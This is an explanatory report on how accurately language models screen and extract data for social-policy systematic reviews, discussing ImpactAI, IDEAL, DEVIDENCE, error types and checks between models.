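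Results depended more on the review than on the choice of model. Across the full set of records, models missed between 18% and 85% of the relevant papers, depending on the review. Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria of seven difficult reviews, splitting compound rules and dropping those that could not be judged from an abstract, but this improved sensitivity only slightly. By contrast, they cite a 2026 test in health technology assessment that reached 100% sensitivity and 86% to 93% specificity after its researchers tuned their set-up on a separate study. A published score from one review is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will screen studies for another.

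Few tests concern social policy. The closest comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review* (Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues, 2025) describes using GPT-4 as a first filter in a review of US policies on the opioid crisis. The search found 45,855 records, and GPT-4 screened the 43,480 that had an abstract. It rejected 96% of them, and staff read the other 1,738 and kept 608. To check the rejections, two reviewers read 150 rejected records from a trial run and found one mistake, then 100 from the full run and found none. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1% of the rejections were wrong.

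A 1% error rate among the 41,742 rejected records would mean 417 relevant studies lost, against 608 kept, so the filter would have found only 59% of the relevant studies. At 4%, the upper end of Rubinstein and colleagues' confidence interval, nearly 1,700 would be lost. Almost any filter has a low error rate on this measure when relevant records are rare, so the check can't be used to distinguish a very good filter from a poor one. Rubinstein and colleagues themselves say that their error rate may be less acceptable for a meta-analysis that needs every eligible study.

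In education, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small model on the screening decisions from a review of AI in undergraduate computing courses. On 8,277 further records, the model kept 31 of the 34 relevant ones and 14% of the irrelevant ones. But the team had already used 138 relevant records, four fifths of all those in the review, for training and testing. A team starting from nothing would have had to find most of the relevant studies by hand before the model could help.

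In psychology, Vembye, Christensen and colleagues (2025) ran three large experiments at the Danish Center for Social Science Research, reported in *Generative pretrained transformer models can function as highly reliable second screeners*. They compared GPT models with the typical performance of human screeners in high-quality reviews rather than with a perfect standard, which is the right comparison for a second screener. They support using the models as second screeners, and they provide guidelines on when to avoid this and free software for building a test set beforehand.

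### Repeated runs and voting

A model's decisions vary more between runs for some criteria than for others. When Cai and colleagues sent identical requests repeatedly, their consistency score ranged from 0.75 to 0.996. Yamoah and colleagues report identical answers at three settings of randomness, but they also describe a method in which the model always takes the most likely next word, which would give identical answers regardless of the setting. A consistent model can still repeat the same mistake every time. Suppliers also change or withdraw hosted models, so a team should save every decision, along with the prompt and the model version. Zabaleta and Lin used downloadable models partly because researchers can archive them.

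Some teams have several models vote on each record. Zabaleta and Lin chose a combination that found every relevant record in their test set, although only 27.5% of the records it kept were relevant. When they applied it to the remaining records and checked 500 of the 36,816 it had rejected, two were relevant. At that rate, it missed about 150 relevant studies and found 1,819, a sensitivity of roughly 93%. This estimate is rough because it rests on two records, but it is more believable than the 100% from the test set, since they chose the combination for its performance on that set. Voting also helps less when models make the same mistakes, and Huotala and colleagues found that models generally agreed with each other.

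### Judging the full texts

At this stage the model receives the whole paper and the stricter criteria, and again returns a decision. Smaller models often failed to give a plain yes or no when given a long document, so Zabaleta and Lin used a second model to convert each answer to a yes or no. When the examples in the prompt included a researcher's reason for each decision and a quotation from the paper, their models' average F2 score rose from 0.55 to 0.63. Reviewers who write down such reasons during a pilot can reuse them in prompts.

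The vaccine tool had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 79% at this stage. It could not read supplementary files, which in economics often contain details of the study design.

Paywalls are a more basic obstacle. A tool that fetches papers automatically gets only the open-access ones, and licences may forbid a team from uploading the rest. Zabaleta and Lin had full texts for 1,012 of the 1,819 records that passed abstract screening. A review should count papers it could not obtain separately from those it rejected, because a tool that silently drops them will make the search look more complete than it was.

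Language may be less of a problem when screening papers with a model than when searching for them. In a test that Clark and colleagues include, GPT-4 made the wrong decision on 46% of English journal articles, 22% of English reports from outside journals and 4% of papers in other languages. Each group had only 50 papers, so the order may be due to chance, but GPT-4's results give no reason to exclude papers in other languages. An English-only query will still miss many of them.

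### References that do not exist

A model that can't search a database may invent references, with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. This happens when people ask a model to list the evidence or add citations to a finished draft. It can't happen when the model only writes the search query or judges the records that a database returns.

Several policy documents have included fabricated references. In November 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025, Fortune) described a report that the consultancy had written for a Canadian province on its shortage of nurses and doctors. The report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. KPMG, another consultancy, withdrew a report on the use of AI in business (Moon, 2026, *A report on the benefits of AI*, Engadget) after GPTZero, which sells software for detecting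 AI text, examined its 45 citations and found that some were fabricated (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*).

In the most serious case, a US federal judge in September 2026 blocked new Department of Health and Human Services rules that cut tens of millions of dollars from local grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. The judge found that the policy relied on nonexistent public health studies, apparently generated by AI, according to HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026). The department had also misrepresented other studies, according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026).

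Checking that each reference exists takes a minute or two. The checker should look up the title in a database or on the publisher's site, because an invented reference may name a real author. This would have caught the invented studies in all three cases. It would not catch a real study that the text misreports, so somebody also has to open the paper and find the passage that supports the claim.

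## Extracting results from papers, step by step

After screening, a review team needs to extract the numbers from the remaining papers. The World Bank has described how ImpactAI does this for field trials, using the Kenyan trial of cash and farm training as its example. The system turns the trial's 35-page paper into database entries, each recording a programme, its comparison group, an outcome and an effect.

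### One trial through the pipeline

Software first converts the PDF into text and tables using optical character recognition, with special handling for sideways tables, and replaces the figures with written descriptions. *Optimal Inflation Rate* (2026), a meta-analysis in monetary economics, used a converter that keeps tables intact because extracting text page by page led to more transcription errors.

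ImpactAI then filters the tables, keeping only those that report main effects for the full sample. In the Kenyan paper, that is three out of twelve. Most tables in a trial report show something else, such as household characteristics before the programme, checks that the groups were alike at the start, or alternative analyses. A table comparing the groups at the start can look much like a results table, and a model that confused the two would record a set of effects close to zero. The system also scores passages of text for relevance, so that later steps have the description of the sampling and the programme as well as the tables.

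The language model next lists the control group and the three treatment arms (cash only, cash with training, and information only). It has to treat cash with training as one arm with two components. From the three remaining tables, it lists eight outcomes: crop production, agricultural knowledge, consumption, food security, child health, school enrolment, savings and labour supply. It also records whether a higher value is better for each outcome, because a programme that reduces days of illness has improved health even though its coefficient is negative.

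A contrast is a comparison between two arms. Comparing each of the three treatment arms with the control group gives three contrasts, and repeating them for eight outcomes gives the 24 estimates. But four arms allow six contrasts, and the three missing from the example include cash with training against cash alone, which a ministry needs when deciding whether to pay for trainers. The ministry can subtract one effect from the other, but it can't calculate the standard error of the difference from the two published standard errors, because both effects use the same control group.

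For each of the 24, the model picks one estimate and collects the sample sizes and whatever the paper reports about the estimate's precision, such as a standard error, confidence interval, p-value or t-statistic. Some economists print t-statistics in brackets where others print standard errors. The Kenyan estimate of 0.31 SD, for example, has a standard error of 0.09 and a t-statistic of about 3.4. If the model mistook 3.4 for the standard error, the trial would get almost no weight in a pooled average.

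The system converts each result to Hedges' g and flags implausible values. A separate language model then checks each entry against the full paper and scores its consistency, covering the effect, interval, arm, outcome and causal interpretation. A person reviews entries with low scores.

### Attaching an effect to the right arm

The World Bank warns that a single linking error "cascades through the entire structure". If the model attaches the 0.31 to the cash-only arm, for example, the database will record the effect of a transfer plus six weeks of training as the effect of cash alone. A meta-analysis of cash transfers will then wrongly include the number, and one of farm training will omit it. If the model misses an arm, the database will lack eight estimates, and if it counts the training as a separate arm, it will search for eight results that don't exist.

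Checks on the numbers alone don't catch this kind of mistake, because 0.31, 0.09 and the interval from 0.13 to 0.49 agree with each other whichever arm they belong to. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract survival times for several groups of patients in a cancer trial. In two groups, it swapped the median survival of the treated patients and the controls, which reversed the apparent effect of the drug. All the swapped numbers were in the trial paper. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, found similar errors in five fields, including social science.

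The Impact Data and Evidence Aggregation Library (IDEAL), which is building an open library of randomised trials from low- and middle-income countries, deals with the problem by having a supervisor check the work of human coders before they extract detailed results. According to IDEAL's *Data extraction principles and objectives*, a coder first lists a paper's experiments, arms, outcomes and results tables, and a supervisor has to approve the list. The data-entry software then generates a question for every possible combination, such as whether Table 3 contains an effect on maths scores, comparing treatment A with the control group, under the first specification. A second approval is required before anyone copies the detailed results.

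The list of questions also helps catch omissions. If a coder overlooks a result, it shows up as a "no" for a particular table, which a supervisor can check in a minute. ImpactAI likewise builds each stage on what the World Bank calls "verified outputs" of the previous one, but the World Bank does not explain who or what verifies them. The second model at the end starts from the existing entries, so it is poorly suited to finding missing ones. A team using such a tool can at least multiply outcomes by contrasts to check the number of entries. If a trial has eight outcomes and three contrasts but the tool returns 21 entries, someone should find out what happened to the other three.

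### Which estimate to record

The instruction to extract "the effect on crop production" is ambiguous because a typical economics paper contains several such effects, and the choice between them can matter more than a copying error.

One choice is whether to extract the effect of offering a programme or the effect of receiving it. The intention-to-treat (ITT) effect is the difference in average outcomes between everyone offered the programme, including households that never took it up, and everyone in the control group. The effect on those who took part is called treatment on the treated (TOT) or, for people whom the offer induced to take part, the local average treatment effect (LATE). Suppose 60% of the households offered a training course attend it, and average harvests among all those offered rise by 0.12 SD. If the offer did nothing for households that stayed away, and no control household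 attended, the effect on those who attended is 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.20 SD. A ministry that can only offer the course should expect 0.12 SD, while an agency that wants to know how much the course helps a farmer who attends needs the 0.20 SD figure. If an extraction tool takes ITT effects from some studies and TOT or LATE effects from others, the pooled average estimates neither the effect of the offer nor the effect of attending.

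IDEAL records the ITT effect by default. It adds the TOT or LATE effect when the paper gives no ITT effect, or when the study's authors explicitly prefer the TOT or LATE effect. Its coders count the preference as explicit if the authors state it, if the abstract and introduction discuss no other estimate, or if the main research question is about the effect on participants.

Another choice is between specifications, the versions of the regression with different control variables. Researchers often randomise within groups such as districts, called strata, so that each district has both treated and untreated villages. IDEAL ranks specifications in eight levels. Its first choice controls only for the strata and the outcome's value before the programme. The second controls for the strata alone, and the third for the strata, the earlier outcome and other variables. IDEAL's reason is that adjusting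 for strata never reduces precision, whereas further controls may or may not help.

The World Bank's ImpactAI has somewhat different rules, listing ITT effects first, then the authors' preferred specification, then standardised coefficients and simple models with suitable controls. When the authors prefer a different column from the one IDEAL ranks highest, IDEAL keeps both, while ImpactAI picks one. Reviewers who worry that authors favour the column with the most striking result have good reason to want both. IDEAL's rules can produce up to three entries for a single outcome and contrast (its preferred ITT and LATE effects and the authors' own LATE or TOT), so the Kenyan trial's 24 could become 72.

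IDEAL records the effect on the full sample and adds effects on subgroups, such as boys and girls, only if they are among the paper's main research questions. Authors often report subgroup effects as an interaction. If the table shows a treatment effect of 0.05 and a "treatment × girl" coefficient of 0.10, the effect on boys is 0.05 and the effect on girls is 0.15. A model that copies the "treatment × girl" row as the effect on girls will record 0.10, which is the difference between the two effects. The standard error beside it is also for the difference, so IDEAL collects the effect on girls only if the authors report a standard error, confidence interval or p-value for the 0.15.

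The remaining rules settle cases that coders would otherwise handle in their own ways.

| What the paper contains | What IDEAL records |
|---|---|
| More than two follow-ups after the programme ended | The first and the last |
| A linear model and a probit model of the same outcome | The linear model, unless the authors prefer the other |
| An index built from several outcomes | The index, plus its components if there are fewer than ten and all appear in the same main-text table |
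| More than 50 outcomes | Only those it can standardise, then only primary outcomes if the paper marks them, then the first 50 in order |
| The same effect in a table and a figure | The table |
| An effect shown only in an appendix | The effect, if the main text discusses it or if it is a null result |

Keeping the null results in the last row reduces publication bias, since authors often move them to appendices.

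IDEAL, led by a World Bank fund, was launched in June 2023 with members from Berkeley, Northwestern, the University of California, Los Angeles, 3ie and Innovations for Poverty Action. More than 20 outside specialists advised on which fields to collect, and a steering committee approved the list in November 2024. The pilot phase takes only peer-reviewed articles in English, so the rules don't yet cover ministry evaluations. A review may also have good reason to choose differently. For example, a review of training courses might want the effect on those who attended. Whether or not it follows IDEAL, the team should write its choices into the protocol and the prompt, because a model will otherwise make them itself, perhaps differently for each paper. Retnanto and colleagues found that their human coders followed unwritten rules, so they conclude that automation needs much more prescriptive coding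 manuals.

### What the World Bank offers as validation

The World Bank compared the pipeline's results with those that seven annotators, each with at least a master's degree in economics, extracted by hand following IDEAL's guidelines. It reports that the pipeline's precision comes close to expert performance in finding the right intervention, outcome and effect size, but it gives no figures for this. It also doesn't say how many papers the annotators coded or how often they agreed with each other.

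Reviewers also need to know how many estimates the pipeline missed, because precision measures only the share of returned estimates that are right. "Close to expert performance" is hard to interpret because, as IDEAL points out, two coders can divide the same trial differently and both be accurate. One might record "training" and "cash", and the other "training" and "training plus cash". IDEAL's own guide still has a placeholder for its target level of agreement between coders.

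The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, written before the public launch, goes further and claims that ImpactAI "guarantees accuracy" because it answers only from a database of validated studies. This restriction protects users against invented studies, but a wrong entry in the database will still pass into an answer. The FAQ also describes annotators who manually verify the information, whereas the newer account sends only low-scoring entries to a person. If the 15,000 trials had 24 estimates each, manually checking all 360,000 entries at five minutes each would take 30,000 hours.

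The World Bank also points out that the average effect in its database, 0.07 SD, matches the averages in other large collections of trials, and that the distribution of effects looks similar. It concludes that the pipeline introduces no systematic bias. The match is evidence against some faults, such as always taking the largest coefficient in a table, which would probably produce a noticeably higher average.

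But the match doesn't show that individual entries are right. If someone shuffled all the effects in the database at random among the trials, the average and the distribution would stay the same, but nearly every entry would be wrong. Attaching effects to the wrong arm of the same trial is a milder form of this error. If the Kenyan trial's effects on crop production were 0.31 for cash with training, 0.10 for cash only and 0.02 for information, swapping the first two would leave the average of the three at 0.14 but triple the apparent effect of cash only. Even errors that do shift the average can be hard to see. If the model got the sign wrong for a random tenth of the entries, the average would fall from 0.07 to 0.056, which many readers would still call a match. Some agreement is likely anyway, because ImpactAI takes papers from J-PAL, Innovations for Poverty Action and 3ie, whose collections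 probably overlap with the ones used for comparison.

The World Bank says it has formalised the extraction task in research on what it calls hierarchical information extraction, which means reconstructing a trial's whole design from the full text. It cites no paper and gives no scores, and no such paper appears to be public. *ImpactAI* (Wang, 2026), a World Bank conference poster, lists what the team evaluates, including citations, coverage of treatments and outcomes, and effect sizes, but also gives no results.

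The World Bank says the pipeline struggles with trials with many arms in combination, papers that report regression coefficients without enough descriptive statistics, and tables that run over many pages. Reviewers of field trials often encounter all three, even if most published trials are simpler. ImpactAI links each finding to its paper, so a user can check the few results that matter most to a decision, but they still have to find the right table and decide whether the pipeline chose the right column.

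### DEVIDENCE

Berkeley's BITSS and the Global Poverty Research Lab at Northwestern University are building a similar database, DEVIDENCE (short for Development Evidence), with more human checking. They want to replace most of the five to six hours a trained coder spends on each study. Their list of fields comes from joint work with the World Bank and J-PAL.

Language models and ordinary code extract the treatment effects and other details. Scripts then check each number against its source, and a second model checks every field against the text. Another AI agent must approve each stage before the next one starts. The DEVIDENCE Fellows, scholars from low- and middle-income countries whom BITSS has recruited, then review every record in a purpose-built application. The system saves each model decision with the evidence for it, and people approve this audit trail before anything enters the database.

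A script that rereads a number can confirm that 0.31 appears in the paper and identify its cell, but it can't confirm that the cell is the right one, so the second model and the fellows have to catch a wrong arm or specification. The audit trail speeds up their work because they can start from the model's evidence without searching the paper. DEVIDENCE also catalogues the variables in the studies' underlying datasets, where available, so that later users can see how a study defined "consumption" or "enrolment" before comparing it with another.

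BITSS still listed its results as forthcoming in late November 2026, so it is not yet clear how many hours the human checks take or how many errors they find. Research teams could use those two figures to judge whether reviewing every record is practical for thousands of papers.

### One prompt or many steps

A team without the World Bank's resources could paste a paper into a chat assistant and ask for a table of results. Evidence is mixed on whether a pipeline does better than this, and the two most useful tests come from outside social policy.

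In *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?*, Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models on 90 papers about field experiments in which two crops are grown together. As with policy trials, one paper can cover several sites, treatments and comparison groups. They compared a single prompt that asked for everything at once, a two-step version in which the model tagged the relevant passages and then built the records from them, and a version with several cooperating agents that used tools. The single prompt scored best with all six models, but its best average was only 0.58 out of 1 on a measure that combines correctness and completeness. The other two versions scored lower partly because they more often returned nothing. On papers where all three versions returned something, the single prompt was still best for four models.

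Lu and colleagues looked at eight papers to see why. The two-step version lost context when it cut the paper down to tagged passages. The agents carried over mistakes from their first attempt, and they returned fifteen records for a paper that had two.

Ren and colleagues found the opposite with cancer trials. With a single prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 55.6% of the survival figures right for the trial in which it swapped the groups. Their own system first sets the names of treatments, patient groups and outcomes, then fills in the table and repeatedly checks the values against the source to correct them. Using the same model, it got the whole table right. This comparison covers one trial, and several of the team work for HopeAI, which supplied one of the models in their wider tests.

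The results may differ because of the text each step worked from. The correction loop went back to the original document each time, whereas the two-step version built its records from a reduced copy. Garg and Fetzer (2026), in *Causal Claims in Economics*, extracted claims from 44,852 economics papers in stages, with the second stage working mainly from summaries written in the first. They also collected effect sizes but left them out of their main analysis because papers report them in such different ways. A meta-analysis needs effect sizes, so each step should be given the relevant pages of the paper. Teams should also give the model one paper at a time. When Tan and D'Souza put several papers into one prompt, both their models scored lower, and one model's score fell by half.

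### A second model

A second model can check the first model's answers, as in ImpactAI, or extract the results again without seeing them. IDEAL uses the second method with human coders, who enter the detailed results separately before a supervisor settles the differences. A separate extraction costs more, but it can find results the first model missed, and the first model's plausible wrong answers can't influence it.

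*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that single models extracted about 80% of items correctly, while items on which GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed were 94% correct. These models are old, but items on which two models agree are probably still more accurate, though both models can make the same mistake. *InterveneBench* (2026), which draws on social-science papers, found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on between 83% and 96% of entries, depending on the field. Automated extraction still failed to recover complete results from tables that ran over several pages, so experts completed them.

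Running one model several times is cheaper. Garg and Fetzer ran their extraction nine times on each paper and kept the claims that appeared in at least four runs. Raising the threshold removes more false claims but also more true ones.

Agreement between runs can also be used to choose which values a person checks. Ren and colleagues' system labels a value as high, medium or low confidence according to how consistent it was across rounds of correction. On 30 cancer trials, 43 of the 63 values with medium or low confidence were wrong, but so were 71 of the 741 high-confidence values. Most of the high-confidence errors came from blurred figures or from several published versions of the same trial, which the system flags separately. People who checked every flagged value would still have missed 21 errors among the 804 values. A pipeline that sends only doubtful entries to a person, as ImpactAI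 does, therefore also needs a random check of the confident ones.

### Fixed fields and quoted cells

If a model records a trial's results in a schema, which is a fixed list of fields with permitted values, no one has to turn free-text descriptions into data. Gaps are also easier to notice, since an empty field for the standard error stands out more than a sentence that doesn't mention one. Every field needs "not reported" as a permitted value, to discourage the model from inventing a value.

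Fixed categories rarely fit at the first attempt. In the pilot for *Optimal Inflation Rate*, the model applied one label inconsistently, so the team extended the permitted values and extracted the pilot papers again before running the full set of 167. Zabaleta and Lin used fixed categories where a list could cover the answers, and free-text evidence under set headings where it couldn't. They also had the model return notes and evidence from the paper with each answer.

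The most useful evidence for a number from a regression table is its table, column heading and row label, along with the value exactly as printed, including brackets. For the Kenyan estimate, this might be the crop production column and the row "cash + training". A checker who sees "cash only" in the row label, beside an entry for cash with training, can spot the error without reading the paper. Ordinary code can also use the printed value to confirm the transcription. A note below the table usually explains whether the brackets hold standard errors or t-statistics, so the model should quote that too.

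## How accurate extraction is, and which items go wrong

Published accuracy scores for extraction by language models range from below 10% to nearly 100%, largely because researchers asked the models for different items and counted errors differently. The scores are easier to interpret when human reviewers extracted the same items from the same studies, since people make many errors too.

### Models and people on the same studies

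The most realistic comparison is a study within a review, which tests review methods inside real, ongoing reviews. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran theirs inside six reviews of health interventions. The teams extracted 9,341 items from 63 studies, both with Claude drafting entries for a person to verify and with people doing all the work as usual. Adjudicators judged the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

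| | Claude with a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Share of available items found (sensitivity) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Share of extracted values that were right (precision) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Items with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. A development study takes a trained coder five to six hours, so the same saving there would cut the work by about an eighth.

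The gap of two percentage points in accuracy is less certain than the confidence intervals suggest. The intervals don't overlap, but their width implies that the 9,341 items were treated as independent. The items came from only 63 papers, and one confusing paper can produce a dozen errors. It is safer to conclude that the AI-assisted method was no worse. The result applies to a person working with Claude, in versions from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, and doesn't show how accurate Claude is alone.

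The teams extracted about 148 items per study, so a major error rate of 2.5% means an average of nearly four per study. The human-only method left about as many.

Human error rates vary as widely as those of models. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a methodological review in which single reviewers typically made errors on 15% to more than 40% of items. Having two people extract each item reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. If each person gets 15% of items wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 2% (0.15²). Their other mistakes will show up as disagreements, which the team can settle. But people often make the same mistake because they share a loose definition. In the open science study, the team corrected about a third of the data-sharing labels it audited, mostly because its reviewers had understood the term differently.

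In *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues had two people record simple facts, such as whether a paper included a conflict-of-interest statement. The two disagreed on six of 416 items (1.4%).

A model can also seem to beat people when it has not. Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, tested two models on 536 papers that simulate the spread of COVID-19. Pairs of human reviewers had agreed on 74% of items, and a third person had settled the rest. GPT-5 matched the settled answers on 82% of items and GPT-4.1 on 78%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 74% measures agreement between two people, while the models' scores measure agreement with the settled answers. If the third person always sided with one of the two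 reviewers, the average reviewer matched the settled answers on 87% of items (the 74% they agreed on, plus half of the other 26%), which is better than GPT-5. The people took about a year, though, and each model run cost less than $10.

### Small error rates add up

A pooled estimate may need ten items from each study, including the treatment arm, the outcome, the follow-up date, the sample sizes and the effect with its standard error. If each item has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. About 18% of studies will contain at least one error, or about seven in a review of 40. The next table gives this share for other cases.

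| Errors per item | 5 items per study | 10 items | 24 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 38% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 71% |
| 9% | 38% | 61% | 90% |

The last row is the error rate that Gartlehner and colleagues measured for Claude with a human check. The last column covers the Kenyan trial's 24 estimates, with each estimate counted as one item.

The table assumes that errors are unrelated, but in practice they cluster in difficult papers. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026), seven models averaged 62% on the hardest of 18 physiology papers, although all seven scored well above 80% overall. Clustering means that fewer studies contain a mistake than the table predicts, but the affected studies contain several. In policy reviews, the difficult papers are likely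 to be the trials with the most arms, so the errors would mainly affect one kind of programme.

A team extracting ten items per study needs an error rate of about 0.5% per item to keep the share of studies with an error below 5%. Both methods in Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison had error rates well above that. A team can get closer by focusing its checks on the few items used to calculate the average, since a wrong standard error changes a study's weight but a wrong publication year doesn't affect the result.

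### Which items are hard

Models do best on single, explicit facts. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*, Claude 2 and GPT-4 extracted 98.7% and 100% of items correctly when researchers gave them the relevant text from the PDFs. Even for these very old models, the difficulty was largely in finding and reading the right passage.

Models score lower when they must extract several linked facts than when they extract one. Tan and D'Souza tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open model, on papers from five fields. They used F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. For single facts about the study, such as its country or sample size, the models scored 0.50 and 0.62 when given one paper at a time. For two or more linked facts, such as a population and its size, they scored 0.20 and 0.30. For the full record of a result (both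 variables, the statistical method, the effect size and any conditions), both scored 0.00.

The scoring was strict, since a record counted only if every part matched a reference that one person had compiled. The paper's error analysis gives a sensitivity of 0.32 to 0.45 on the same task, which doesn't fit with a score of zero. Scores still fall steeply from single facts to linked ones, and a meta-analysis needs the linked ones. Social science had the lowest overall score of the five fields, 0.19 for GPT-5.2 and 0.25 for Qwen3-VL. Its eleven papers reported associations involving compassion and burnout, so the scores are only a rough guide to accuracy on field trials. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* also reports lower accuracy for social science studies (72%) than for clinical ones (82%).

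The Asian Development Bank's comparison is the closest to policy evidence. Retnanto and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on studies of education and mobile health programmes. Gemini was best at describing the studies and identifying their outcomes. All three models made errors with numbers, particularly when a result depended on several tables. They also failed to calculate effect sizes when a paper gave only raw figures. A team can avoid this by having the model extract the raw figures and using ordinary code for the calculation. Some of the other answers counted as errors may only have departed from unwritten rules that the human coders followed.

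Extraction from government documents can miss most of the relevant material. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten papers and policy documents about health objectives in town planning, with either simpler or fuller instructions based on the review's protocol. Accuracy on citation details was 83% with one set of instructions and 100% with the other. On open questions, such as a policy's strengths and weaknesses, it was 10% and 16%. Claude returned 26 relevant passages with the simpler instructions and 47 with the fuller ones, while a person had collected 206. Most of what Claude returned was usable, but a reviewer relying on it would have seen less than a quarter of the material.

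### Four kinds of error

Some kinds of error are easier for a checker to notice than others. The examples in the table use the Kenyan trial, in which cash with training raised crop production by 0.31 SD.

| Kind of error | Example | Will a checker notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No entry for savings | Rarely, unless they count the entries |
| Wrong number | 0.13 instead of 0.31 | Yes, if they look at the table |
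| Right number, wrong place | 0.31 recorded for cash only | Only if they read the row and column labels |
| Invented value | A standard error that the paper doesn't report | Yes, if they search the paper for it |

Omissions are the most common error. In April 2025, researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini on 58 reports of medical trials. Missing items made up 88% of the errors, wrong values made up 10%, and the rest were vague answers or wrong units. The models found between 21% and 76% of the statistical results, depending on the model and the prompt. Most of the data they returned was correct.

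When the researchers wrote prompts that named the outcomes to look for, such as bone density at the hip and spine, the models found about 15% more of the items on average, with almost no loss of precision. Merging the three models' answers added 6%, and asking a model to review its own answers added 2%. A policy team can likewise name its outcomes, the study arms it wants and the follow-up dates in its prompts.

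Some omissions are obvious, as when one of the six models that Lu and colleagues tested on crop trials returned nothing for 42 of 90 papers. A single missing row among 24 is much harder to notice, and the risk of omissions grows with the number of results in a paper. Tan and D'Souza's models found 45% of the results in papers with up to five, and 32% in papers with more than 30. Human checking doesn't catch every omission. In Gartlehner and colleagues' reviews, about a tenth of the available items were still missing after a person had checked Claude's entries.

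Wrong numbers are easier to catch, because the checker can compare the entry with the table. One model in the April 2025 test reported a control group of 32 people where the paper had 17. Some wrong numbers come from converting the PDF to text. Two of the physiology papers were available only as scanned images, and the character-recognition software garbled the exponents. Every model that works from the same converted text gets the same wrong number, so the checker should look at the original page.

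Misplaced numbers are the most dangerous extraction errors for a meta-analysis. In Tan and D'Souza's test, 15.5% of the wrong answers about pairs of variables had the two variables reversed, with the outcome as the cause. Of the wrong answers that included a statistical method, 21.6% had a correct pair of variables attached to the wrong method, effect or condition. This happened mostly in papers that use the same variables in several analyses, as almost every economics paper with a regression table does.

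Invented values are rarer, and a prompt that pushes for completeness can cause them. One open-source system, built on GPT-4o, prompted the model for items in groups of four, then again for each item it had marked as missing. On ten psoriasis trials that reported nearly everything, this method got 96% of items right. On trials of therapy for insomnia, where many items were absent, it got 55%, the worst of the four methods the developers tried. It returned a value for 97% of the items human coders had left blank. Ministry evaluations often lack standard deviations and group sizes, so a method that scored well on complete reports could fill their gaps with guesses.

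### Agreement between two models

When two models extract the same items separately, their disagreements can show a team which answers to check. On reports of prostate cancer trials, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed on 342 of 391 pairs of answers, and 94% of the answers they agreed on were right. Where they disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. If a person had correctly settled the 49 disagreements, about 21 wrong answers would have remained, roughly 5% of the total. Each model alone was wrong on 10% or 11%, so checking one item in eight would have roughly halved the errors.

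The researchers also showed each model the other's answer and asked it to reconsider. This turned half of the disagreements into agreements, but only 76% of these were correct. Agreement after discussion is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement between answers the models gave independently, and it is better to send disagreements to a person.

Agreement is less informative on items that depend on interpretation. *Frontier Lag (2026)*, an audit of how academic papers report what AI can do, used models to extract details from those papers. On the subjective items that mattered most, two of the models had an agreement score of at least 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That leaves a good deal of disagreement, and the models could also agree on a wrong answer.

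When models agree with each other but not with the reference standard, the reference standard may be wrong. Romanov and colleagues found several errors in the published dataset they used as an answer key, including a wrong conversion factor, because nearly every model disagreed with it. Cinar and colleagues recommend checking the human data in such cases. A team that uses agreement as a check should use models from different companies, because two versions of one company's model probably share more mistakes.

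A model that reviews finished entries is a weaker check than a second extraction. Stewart-Evans and colleagues planted 39 errors in a table of human-extracted data by swapping the contents of rows and columns, changing dates and inserting random sentences. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the table with the source documents. It found two of the errors, though it was checking five documents at once, and newer models may do much better. Even so, a team that uses a model as its reviewer should first plant errors and count how many the model finds.

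### Risk of bias and other judgements

Reviewers usually assess risk of bias in randomised trials with the RoB 2 tool, which covers five areas: randomisation, departures from the intended programme, missing outcome data, outcome measurement, and selective reporting of results. They rate each area as low risk, some concerns or high risk, and give the trial an overall rating.

Models agree with experts less often on risk-of-bias ratings than on extracted facts. In the tests that Clark and colleagues reviewed, tools got between 10% and 56% of these ratings wrong (median 27%), compared with 4% to 31% of extracted items (median 14%). The reference ratings are expert judgements, and experts using RoB 2 often disagree with each other, so some of the ratings counted as wrong may be defensible.

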